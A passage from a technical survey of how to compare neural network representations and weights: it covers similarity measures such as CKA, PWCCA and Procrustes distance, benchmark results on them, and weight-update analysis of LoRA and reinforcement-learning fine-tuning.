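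This objection applies to using calibrated maxima to rank models. The 5% guarantee still holds for testing whether any two layers are related. Ranking is safer when the layers are fixed in advance, for example by always comparing layers halfway through each network, as Shi and colleagues did in the comparison that left global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also disputes the purely local reading, based on the spanning-tree overlap discussed earlier.

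### Other probe inputs, other rankings

Even an unbiased score applies only to the kind of input that produced it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how much scores depend on the dataset, using 64 image models and 23 datasets. It computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between every two datasets.

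The correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so scores on one dataset account for a little over half of the variation in scores on another. The ranking of model pairs is fairly consistent across datasets, but the scores themselves are not. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity were stable, and those in the middle varied most. The choice of probe inputs therefore matters most for the comparisons that are hardest to judge.

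Rankings of the model pairs agreed more between datasets with similar content. On medical images and a set of aircraft photographs, the pairs ranked differently than on almost all the other datasets. Consistency across datasets also depended on how the models were trained, but little on their architecture. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent between models trained on labels and models trained on images with captions.

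The choice of inputs affects whether similarity is related to accuracy. On datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations also had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations.

Drawing more inputs from the same dataset cannot fix this, though it does make the score more precise. For a dataset the size of ImageNet, 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately.

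### A procedure for comparing two models

The following steps guard against most of these distortions at little extra cost:

1. Choose probe inputs that suit the question, and add a second set of a different kind. Use more inputs than neurons if possible.
2. Fix the layers and the preprocessing before looking at any scores. Check whether a few inputs or neurons dominate the Gram matrices, and recompute the score without them.
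3. Compute debiased CKA together with a measure that has different weaknesses, such as Procrustes distance or neighbour overlap.
4. Shuffle the inputs at least 200 times to get the null baseline. If the result is the best of many layer pairs, repeat the whole search for each shuffle.
5. Repeat the comparison on several random subsets of the inputs and report the spread. Draw each subset without replacement. Otherwise the same input appears more than once, and its inner products with its own copies restore the bias that debiased CKA removes.
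6. Compute the same scores for two models trained independently on the same task, with the same architecture and different random starts.

The last step is needed because shuffling only shows whether two layers are more similar than chance, which is true of most layers that process the same inputs. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. In the early layers, CKA was high in both comparisons, although the filters looked completely different. If a fine-tuned model and its base score 0.9, and two independently trained models also score 0.9 on the same inputs, the score is not evidence that the first pair has a common origin.

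## Tests of whether the measures detect real differences

Calibration can show that two layers are more alike than chance, but not that a measure responds to the differences an analyst cares about. Testing that would require pairs of networks whose true similarity is known, and none exist because people disagree about what "similar" should mean for trained networks. Researchers use substitute tests, which Klabunde and colleagues sort into two kinds. Grounding by design builds groups of networks or layers so that members of the same group should be more alike than members of different groups. Grounding by prediction checks whether the score tracks differences in the networks' outputs.

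Grounding by design relies on the assumption that the intended difference is present inside the networks and that no unintended difference is larger. Grounding by prediction relies on the assumption that networks with different outputs have different representations and, less safely, that networks with similar outputs have similar ones. The network whose activations formed a picture of two elephants while its predictions stayed the same is a counterexample to the second assumption. Each test also covers only some kinds of difference, so a measure can do well on one test and badly on another.

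### Finding the matching layer

For the layer-matching test, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often the two were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

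They then repeated the test on the encoders of ten transformers trained to translate English into German. They recorded activations at four points in each of an encoder's 12 sublayers. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over those four points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
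| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| Guessing | 11% | 8% |

On the convolutional networks, the CCA measures did little better than guessing, except for the mean CCA correlation, which did much worse, at 1.4%. This suggests a systematic bias toward the wrong layers. Layer width is a likely cause. For unrelated layers, the mean squared CCA correlation is about p/n, where p is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of inputs. If every image position counts as a separate column, the first layers of these networks have 16,384 columns. With 50,000 training images, they would score about 0.33 even when compared with unrelated layers, while a later layer with 4,096 columns would score about 0.08. Wide layers would then tend to get the highest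 CCA scores, whichever layer they were compared with.

The transformers had 75,804 rows of activations, one per token, far more than the number of neurons in such layers. Every measure passed the test there, and linear CKA scored below both PWCCA and CCA at three of the four recording points. The exception was the point just after the network rescales each neuron separately. Such rescaling doesn't affect CCA, so its accuracy was the same before and after, but linear CKA's rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. The relative size of the neurons' activations evidently helps to identify a layer.

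The original result therefore supports the conclusion that CKA is much better than CCA at matching layers when they are wide relative to the number of inputs, but that CCA can be as good or better when inputs are plentiful. CKA was also the only measure in the study that showed a meaningful correspondence between layers of different architectures, although both architectures were convolutional.

Layer matching is also an easy test because a measure that detected only a layer's depth would score 100%, even if it could not tell a good network from a bad one.

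### Responding to changes that matter

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compares PWCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance using two requirements borrowed from statistics, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity means that a measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specificity means that it does not respond to other changes.

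The specificity test compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the results. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model, including the first and the last, so the random start had a larger effect than depth. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance fell between the two measures, and the difference between layers exceeded the effect of the random start once the layers were four or five apart.

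To check sensitivity, the researchers deleted a layer's principal components one at a time, starting with the weakest, and compared what remained with the original. They measured how much useful information was left by the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to judge from the layer's activations whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the usual distance between two models with different random starts. The thresholds for the last layer of BERT were as follows:

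| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA detected the change. Ding and colleagues conclude that CKA does not detect changes outside the top 10 principal components. This fits CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions.

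They then replaced these checks with a benchmark:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or random start.
2. Measure a function of each, such as the accuracy of a probe, and take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Report the rank correlation between the two.

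A high correlation means that representations far from the reference also perform differently from it. This is a fairer test of specificity than the first check, because networks trained from different random starts sometimes differ in ability, and detecting those differences now counts in a measure's favor. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the tests.

| What varied | Function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
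|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: random start and layer | Probe on question-and-answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: random start and deleted components | Probe on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning run, same base | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: base and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: base and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
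| Image network: random start | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The case for Procrustes distance is that it avoids the worst failures of CKA and PWCCA. It was never last of the three on a language test, while the other two each led on some tests and trailed on others. Its overall lead on the language tests was small, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On images, Procrustes and CKA were nearly level at 0.30 and 0.31, and there were too few inputs to compute PWCCA.

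The benchmark contains 30,480 examples, but 26,600 of them come from the test on corrupted images, which uses only 100 networks. Each network counts once for each combination of 14 layers and 19 kinds of corruption. No measure did well on this test or on the antonym and number tests. Ding and colleagues offer these tests as a challenge for future measures, and suggest that the models may have differed too little in accuracy for any measure to detect. For now, a similarity score on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how two separately trained models will differ on unusual ones.

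### The ReSi benchmark

The ReSi benchmark, which Klabunde and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets. Seven architectures classify images, three classify text, and four are graph neural networks, which classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations.

| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
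| Accuracy difference | Give lower similarity to models whose accuracy differs more |
| Output difference | Give lower similarity to models whose individual predictions differ more |
| Random labels | Separate models trained on true labels from models that memorised random ones |
| Shortcuts | Separate models by how far they could rely on a planted clue to the answer |
| Augmentation | Separate models by how much their training data had been altered, for instance with noise |
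| Layer order | Give lower similarity to layers that are further apart in one network |

Every test except the layer-order test uses only the last hidden layer, because that layer is directly linked to the model's predictions. In the shortcut test for images, the clue is a small dot whose colour matches the class in a set share of the training images. The team then placed dots of random colours on the test images and checked that models which had relied on the dot became less accurate. They dropped groups of models that did not behave differently enough. This makes the grouping more trustworthy, but the benchmark therefore seldom tests whether the measures detect small differences.

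No measure was best for every type of data. Averaged over all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures neighbour overlap, was best for images, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, in line with Ding and colleagues' findings. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

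The next table gives results for BERT, a language model, on film reviews and ResNet18, an 18-layer image model, on photographs. Each cell lists the BERT result first. The accuracy, output and layer-order rows are rank correlations, where 0 means no relation. The other rows measure how well the scores separate pairs of models within a group from pairs across groups. In those rows, 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.29 with three groups of five models. The BERT augmentation test had two groups, so chance there is about 0.44.

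| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 | −0.33 / −0.02 |
| Output difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 | −0.32 / 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.90 |
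| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 |

Almost any measure distinguished the image models that had relied on the coloured dot from those that had not. For BERT, where the clue was an extra token at the start of the sentence, CKA was barely better than chance and even neighbour overlap was far from perfect, possibly because the BERT models came from different pre-trained models, whose differences could hide the effect of the clue. PWCCA put BERT's layers in perfect order but failed on ResNet18. Kornblith and colleagues' test showed the same split between narrow and wide layers.

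Differences in accuracy were hard to detect in both BERT and ResNet18. The output test is more informative than the accuracy test because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. But even on the output test, none of the 24 measures exceeded a correlation of 0.56 for BERT or 0.45 for ResNet18, so a similarity score can't replace a direct comparison of two models' predictions.

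Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes Procrustes distance with and without first scaling the two layers to the same overall size. Omitting the scaling raised the score for detecting random labels in BERT from 0.49 to 0.86, probably because training on random labels had changed the size of the activations. For a graph network, omitting it lowered the correlation with output differences from 0.63 to −0.18.

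*ReSi* has become a proving ground for new measures. In May 2026, *From Layers to Networks* reported the best results so far on its accuracy and output tests for several language and image models, and on a test of unusual inputs from Ding and colleagues. The method turns each centred Gram matrix K̄ into a table of probabilities for a random walk from one input to another:

P = (1/n)11ᵀ + αK̄

The constant α is small enough to keep every entry from being negative. One variant then compares t steps of the walk instead of one. Because the rows and columns of K̄ sum to zero, all the mixed terms in the product vanish:

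Pᵗ = (1/n)11ᵀ + αᵗK̄ᵗ

Centring removes the first term and normalising removes αᵗ, so for linear CKA the new score is the ordinary one with K̄ᵗ in place of K̄. This raises every variance in the CKA formula to the power t. If one direction has ten times the variance of another, it contributes 100 times as much to the layer's overlap with itself in ordinary CKA, and 10,000 times as much with t = 2. The variant is therefore even less sensitive to low-variance directions than CKA, which Ding and colleagues had already found to be too insensitive to them. The earlier network-level comparison multiplies the tables for several layers. The claims come from the inventors of the measures, and independent tests would make them more convincing.

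### Comparing measures with behaviour

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared eight similarity measures with nine measures of behaviour. They used 19 image models, including untrained copies of some architectures, and 20 datasets ranging from altered ImageNet pictures to faces and flowers. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, usually from its second-to-last layer. They then measured how much each pair of models agreed, for instance on which images they got wrong or which classes they confused.

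| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Regression did badly because it is too flexible. It could predict the activations of untrained networks well from those of trained ones, so its score hardly distinguished the two. Bo and colleagues quantified how well each measure separated groups of models with d′, the gap between the average scores within and across groups divided by their spread. For trained against untrained models, d′ was 3.73 for Procrustes distance but only 0.55 for regression and 0.57 for CCA.

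Procrustes, CKA and RSA best separated trained from untrained models, and every behavioural measure separated them too, so much of the correlation with behaviour may come from this one contrast. This is a weakness in the study because few analysts need a similarity score to tell trained from untrained models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at coarse distinctions and did not fully explore finer ones, such as different random starts. ReSi's output test does use models that differ only in their training run, and its correlations were much lower.

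Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons, was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. Behavioural measures hardly separated them, and the best had a d′ of 0.61. Whether soft matching did well depends on the purpose of the comparison. Bo and colleagues use behaviour as the standard, so they give little weight to sensitivity to architecture. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) instead judges measures by how well they separate models by architecture or training method. It reports that combining measures that capture different aspects of similarity separates the models better, which is a further reason to report more than one measure.

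### Choosing a measure for the question

The tests agree well enough to suggest a starting point for some common questions.

| Question | Measure to try first | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers correspond in two separately trained networks? | CKA | On transformers with many inputs, PWCCA was often better |
| Has a layer lost useful information outside its strongest directions? | Procrustes distance, or PWCCA with many more inputs than neurons | PWCCA also reacts strongly to different random starts |
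| Do two text classifiers make similar predictions? | Distance correlation or CKA | Correlations were only about 0.5 in the BERT example |
| Do two image classifiers make similar predictions? | Jaccard similarity for models that differ only in their training run, Procrustes distance for very different ones | The evidence for Procrustes includes untrained models |
| Do two models rely on different clues? | Neighbour overlap | It did only moderately well on BERT |
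| Will two models differ on unusual inputs? | None | Running both models on such inputs is more reliable |

Distance correlation uses the same formula as CKA, but with centred distances between inputs instead of inner products. It ranked close to CKA on language models. The recommendations for predictions and clues are based mainly on last-layer results from classifiers, so they may not hold for earlier layers or for models that generate text.

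### Do the rankings hold for models with a shared base?

Most of the evidence comes from separately trained networks, where a good measure has to ignore differences caused by random initialization. This matters less when comparing a derived model with its base, because the derived model inherits the base's weights. The harder task there is detecting small changes, so sensitivity matters more, and the ranking of the measures could reverse.

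In one test, Ding and colleagues compared the measures on 100 BERT models. Other researchers had fine-tuned the models from a single base to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. On misleading pairs, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked these differences in accuracy best, followed closely by Procrustes distance, with CKA last. The differences between the measures were statistically significant at most layers.

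On the test that varied random initialization and layer depth, the order was reversed, with CKA first and PWCCA last. This is plausibly because fine-tuned copies of one model still share their strongest directions, so they differ in weaker ones, to which CKA gives little weight. The distances came only from ordinary sentence pairs, so at least in this case, comparing models with a shared base can reveal something about how they will behave on inputs the analyst never tried.

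The antonym and number tests used 100 smaller BERT models, ten fine-tuned from each of ten bases. Only nine of the 99 models compared with the reference shared its base. The correlations were much lower, but the mixture of bases may not be the cause, because the tests also differ in other ways, including how much the models varied in accuracy.

ReSi's results suggest a different conclusion. For two of its three language architectures, ALBERT and SmolLM2, the team fine-tuned all models of an architecture from the same pre-trained model. It used different pre-trained models for BERT because fine-tuning alone changes BERT so little that groups of models would have been trivial to tell apart. CKA had the best overall rank for language. Both image transformers in ReSi also started from a single pre-trained model for each size, but they are only two of the seven image architectures. The overall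 rankings mix models with and without a shared pre-trained base, so they do not show which measure is best for either kind.

The two benchmarks' results are compatible if which measure works best depends on how much the models differ. ReSi's groups are designed to differ a lot, for instance in whether a model learned true or random labels, and such training may alter a layer's strongest directions. Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned models had the same training task and similar accuracy on ordinary data. So for a small update, a high CKA is weak evidence that the models are alike, and Procrustes distance is the safer first choice. PWCCA is worth adding when there are many more inputs than neurons.

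None of these benchmarks includes merged models or models with pruned weights. The closest substitute is Ding and colleagues' deletion of principal components, which removes information from a layer's activations without changing any weights. The benchmarks also omit the simplest comparison for models that share a base, which is the distance between matching neurons without realignment. Rotating one layer onto the other could hide a change that this distance would show. ReSi does not test how often that happens, because its 24 measures don't include the unaligned distance.

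## Comparing weights when two models share a base

An analyst can compare a derived model with its base without using probe inputs. Subtracting each weight matrix W in the base from the matching matrix W′ in the derived model gives the update, ΔW = W′ − W. The update contains everything that training changed in that matrix, including changes that no chosen input would reveal, but it does not show what those changes do.

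Subtracting a base model's weights from a derived model's is meaningful because the derived model keeps the base's numbering of neurons. The difference, ΔW, is the sum of all the training steps that separate the two. This shared history also lets weights serve as evidence of a model's origin. Without a common numbering, the difference means little, even if two networks compute the same function. For example, if W has independent random entries with mean zero, shuffling its rows produces a matrix that differs from W by about √2 times the norm of W, as much as an unrelated matrix would.

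Some modifications can leave the weights of a base model and its descendant no longer corresponding. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated or reordered parts of two layers in a language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, without changing its outputs. They then trained the altered model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the weights that training changed with those from a run on the unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

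Deleting whole neurons changes the shape of a matrix, so the analyst needs to know which neurons remain before comparing them. Pruning that only sets individual weights to zero avoids this problem. If the vocabulary changes, a row of the embedding table, which has one row per token, may represent a different token. The analyst then has to match rows by the token's text, and new tokens have no counterpart. Rounding 32-bit weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, also changes nearly every entry by up to 0.4%, even without any training.

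### Measures for a single matrix

Analysts usually compute the measures below separately for each layer and each type of matrix, such as the attention and feed-forward matrices of a transformer, because a single figure for the whole model can hide a large change in one small matrix. Here ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries, and σᵢ are the singular values of ΔW.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
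|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the update | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ | Large relative changes in weak directions |
| Cosine between flattened weights | Sum of the products of matching entries, divided by ‖W‖ ‖W′‖ | Most small updates, and any uniform rescaling |
| Share of entries changed | Entries where ΔW exceeds a tolerance, divided by all entries | How large the changes are |
| Effective rank of the update | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | The size of the update and how it relates to W |
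| Overlap of leading singular vectors | Cosines between the top k singular vectors of W and W′ | Changes in singular values, and changes outside the top k |

The cosine is the least sensitive of these. If the update is at right angles to W and has relative size δ, the cosine is 1/√(1 + δ²), so an update of 10% still gives 0.995. Two models fine-tuned from the same base with exactly opposite updates of 1% would have a cosine of 0.9998. A better way to compare such models is to subtract the base from each and take the cosine between the two updates.

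Effective rank has more than one definition. The table uses the participation ratio described earlier. Another definition scales the singular values to sum to 1, then takes the exponential of their entropy. For singular values of 3 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.22 and the entropy version is 1.75, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

### A 1% update that doubles a response

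Suppose W is diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1, and fine-tuning adds diag(0, 0.1). The update has a Frobenius norm of 0.1 and W has a norm of 10.0005, so the relative change is 1%. The cosine between the flattened original and fine-tuned matrices is about 0.99995. Yet the response to the second input doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

The other measures do not reveal the doubling either. One entry in four has changed, the update has rank 1, and the singular vectors are the same two axes as before. To find such a change, one can compute ‖W′v‖ / ‖Wv‖ for each input singular vector v of W. Here the ratio is 1 for the first direction and 2 for the second.

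An update of the same relative size can also rotate the singular vectors a lot. Let W be diag(1.001, 1) and add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The relative change is again 1%, but both singular vectors turn by about 44 degrees, because the two singular values were almost equal and a small change was enough to mix their directions. The plane the vectors span stays the same, so comparing whole subspaces avoids mistaking this rotation for a large change. If U and U′ hold the top k singular vectors of W and W′ as columns, the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. With k = 2, both angles in this example are zero.

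### New singular vectors after low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer parameters by freezing the base weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. The tuned matrix is W + (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed scaling factor, so the update has rank at most r. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two methods change a model in the same way when they reach similar accuracy.

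One of the ten leading singular vectors of a tuned matrix counts as an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix, ignoring sign, is below a chosen threshold. This can happen even though the original singular vectors span the whole space, because the tuned vector can be spread evenly across them. In 4,096 dimensions, its largest cosine can then be as low as 1/64.

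In the language model LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten leading vectors, and neither did a LoRA model of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics. In RoBERTa, a smaller model, the entropy-based effective rank of the updates was consistently above 400 for full fine-tuning. For LoRA with r = 768, which equals the model's width and so doesn't limit the rank of the update, it was above 100 with α = 2r but below 50 with α = 8. The nominal rank of a LoRA update is therefore only an upper bound on how many directions it uses.

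Intruder dimensions seem to contribute to forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the error on pre-training text, but no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues then shrank the top intruder dimension in each matrix of a LLaMA2-7B model to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring original singular vector increased forgetting, so the benefit depends on which strong direction is shrunk.

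The number of intruder dimensions is a more useful measure of forgetting when comparing LoRA models with one another than when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. In most comparisons after training on a single task, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning had no intruder dimensions. For models trained on code, counting intruders among all the singular vectors instead of the top ten also made the two methods look very similar.

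*VeFA* (2025) objects that the cosine between singular vectors is not invariant to symmetries such as reordering neurons, and proposes a definition based on subspaces. The objection matters little for an ordinary fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning does not reorder neurons relative to the base model, and reordering both models in the same way leaves every cosine unchanged. Subspaces are still worth using because, as in the last example, individual singular vectors can rotate when their singular values are nearly equal.

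### Concentration matters more than size

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tried to predict how strong a LoRA update must be before an intruder dimension appears. For a square matrix with p singular values sᵢ, their critical strength is

θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z / (z² − sᵢ²)

Here z is slightly above the largest singular value of W. The formula assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to W. An intruder should appear once the update's largest singular value exceeds the threshold θ. This threshold never exceeds z, and it falls when many singular values of W lie close to the largest.

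They multiplied each trained update by a range of factors and recorded when the first intruder appeared. Across 18 LoRA updates, the formula's prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the layers. Assigning every layer the median observed threshold for its model did about as well, at 83%. Using the largest singular value of W as the threshold achieved 71%, but ranked the layers slightly better than the formula did. Unlike the median, the formula doesn't require testing a range of factors, and a version that averages two ways of choosing z reached 98%.

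Their artificial updates give clearer evidence about the cause. The researchers added these updates, all of the same size, to about 24 matrices of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. When the update lay in a single random direction, every matrix developed an intruder dimension at about the predicted strength. No matrix developed one at any strength when the update followed W's own leading directions. When the update was spread over 16 random directions, intruders appeared only once it was three times as strong.

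Full fine-tuning spread its update over about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, so its strongest new direction had less than 1% of the critical strength in a typical layer. LoRA concentrates a comparable update in at most r directions. Whether intruder dimensions appear also depends heavily on the base model. With the same training recipe and r = 256, they appeared in 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B and none in OLMo-2-7B. Halving the learning rate lowered Mistral's share to 27%.

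### Are reinforcement-learning updates sparse?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually has the model write its own answers and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after each kind of training. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged.

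They counted two weights as equal if the difference was no more than 10⁻⁵. The choice of tolerance matters, as their own figures show, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.000008, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

| RL-trained model | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
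|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |

Eurus appears to have changed far less than DeepSeekMath under the looser tolerance, but nearly as much under the stricter one. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to each weight, which for bfloat16 in effect tests whether the stored values are identical. They still found a clear contrast on other models, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and usually less than 19% after supervised fine-tuning.

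A weight can receive gradients throughout training and still have the same stored value in both models. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after it. A change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight to alter its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical step at the paper's learning rate moves a weight by about 0.000003, so about 26 such steps in the same direction are needed before the stored value changes. Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy in which these small steps add up, but the published model contains only the rounded values.

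Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, which largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding can't fully explain it, because the 32-bit copy would let repeated small steps accumulate. They propose that the pre-trained weights bias RL towards changing particular positions. In five RL runs from one base, with different data and algorithms, the changed positions overlapped more than chance would predict. For the query matrix of one attention layer, the Jaccard overlap was 0.58, against 0.43 for random positions. Changes were also less common in the entries that matter most to W's leading directions and more common in small weights.

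Rounding could also produce part of this pattern. All five runs started from the same weights, so rounding would hide changes to the same large weights in each run, even if the true updates had nothing in common. A fairer baseline would shuffle positions only among weights of similar size. Mukherjee and colleagues point to the training data instead. Supervised training on a model's own filtered answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while an RL-type method on unfamiliar data left about 7% unchanged. Some of these models are public and were trained with different settings, so the data may not be the only cause.

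Two updates can change the same weights in different directions. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) alter the same two entries, but their cosine is 0. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared updates layer by layer using cosine and found that updates from different supervised models follow shared directions, while updates from different RL models do not. It also reports that RL changes the middle layers most, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly all layers of the models they examined.

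A sparse update need not be low-rank. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix gives a full-rank update that leaves 99.98% of the entries unchanged. Plain rank also counts directions that contain only rounding error, which is a reason to report effective rank.

Comparing singular vectors depends less on single entries. In Qwen3-8B, Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely changed the leading singular values and rotated the leading subspaces only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. They found the same contrast in Qwen3-14B models that performed about equally well on mathematics. To explain the small rotations, they give a theorem that limits rotation to the size of the update divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. Xie and Alanwar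 tested a related condition on LoRA updates and found that it failed in all 9,840 layer scans because the gaps were too small. The measurements therefore support the small rotations after RL better than the theorem does.

### When weight distance and activation distance disagree

The size of ΔW weights all input directions equally, but the effect on activations depends on which directions the inputs lie along. If X holds a layer's inputs as columns, the update changes the layer's output by ΔWX, before any nonlinearity. In the earlier example with W = diag(10, 0.1), adding diag(0, 10) gives a relative weight change of about 100%, but the activations do not change if the second input is zero for every probe input. The update could still affect activations on inputs outside the probe set, which is one reason to monitor weights as well as activations for hidden behaviour.

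The smaller update from the earlier example, diag(0, 0.1), can have a large effect if the second input is large. For the input (1, 100), it changes the output from (10, 10) to (10, 20), a relative change of 71% from a weight change of 1%. The ratio ‖ΔWX‖ / ‖WX‖, computed with inputs X recorded from the base model, measures this effect for one matrix in isolation. It does not include the effect of later layers. If the next layer multiplies the second output by 100, the input (0, 1) produces a change from 10 to 20 in that layer, although the first matrix's output rises only from 0.1 to 0.2.

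Xie and Alanwar measured how much equally large updates can differ in their effect on a language model. They applied a LoRA update to Mistral-7B at twice its trained strength, either only to the layers above their predicted threshold or only to those below it, keeping the total size the same. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 4.9 to 9,340 when they updated the layers above the threshold and to 39 when they updated those below. Doubling the update made this an extreme test, and in Qwen and Llama models, updating the layers above the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as updating those below.

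In a comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also found that neither the size of the weight change nor the sparsity of the update consistently predicted forgetting. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's, was a much better predictor. Measured only on the new task, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. An analyst who can run both models on the new task will therefore probably learn more about forgetting from their outputs than from the size of the weight change.

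## What fine-tuning changes at each layer

Researchers can measure how much fine-tuning changed each layer's activations by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs. Most comparisons find little change near the input and more near the output, which has led many researchers to conclude that fine-tuning mainly affects the late layers. This pattern holds for many short training runs, but there are exceptions, and part of the pattern appears only because each layer's input already reflects the changes in earlier layers.

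### Early results on BERT and its successors

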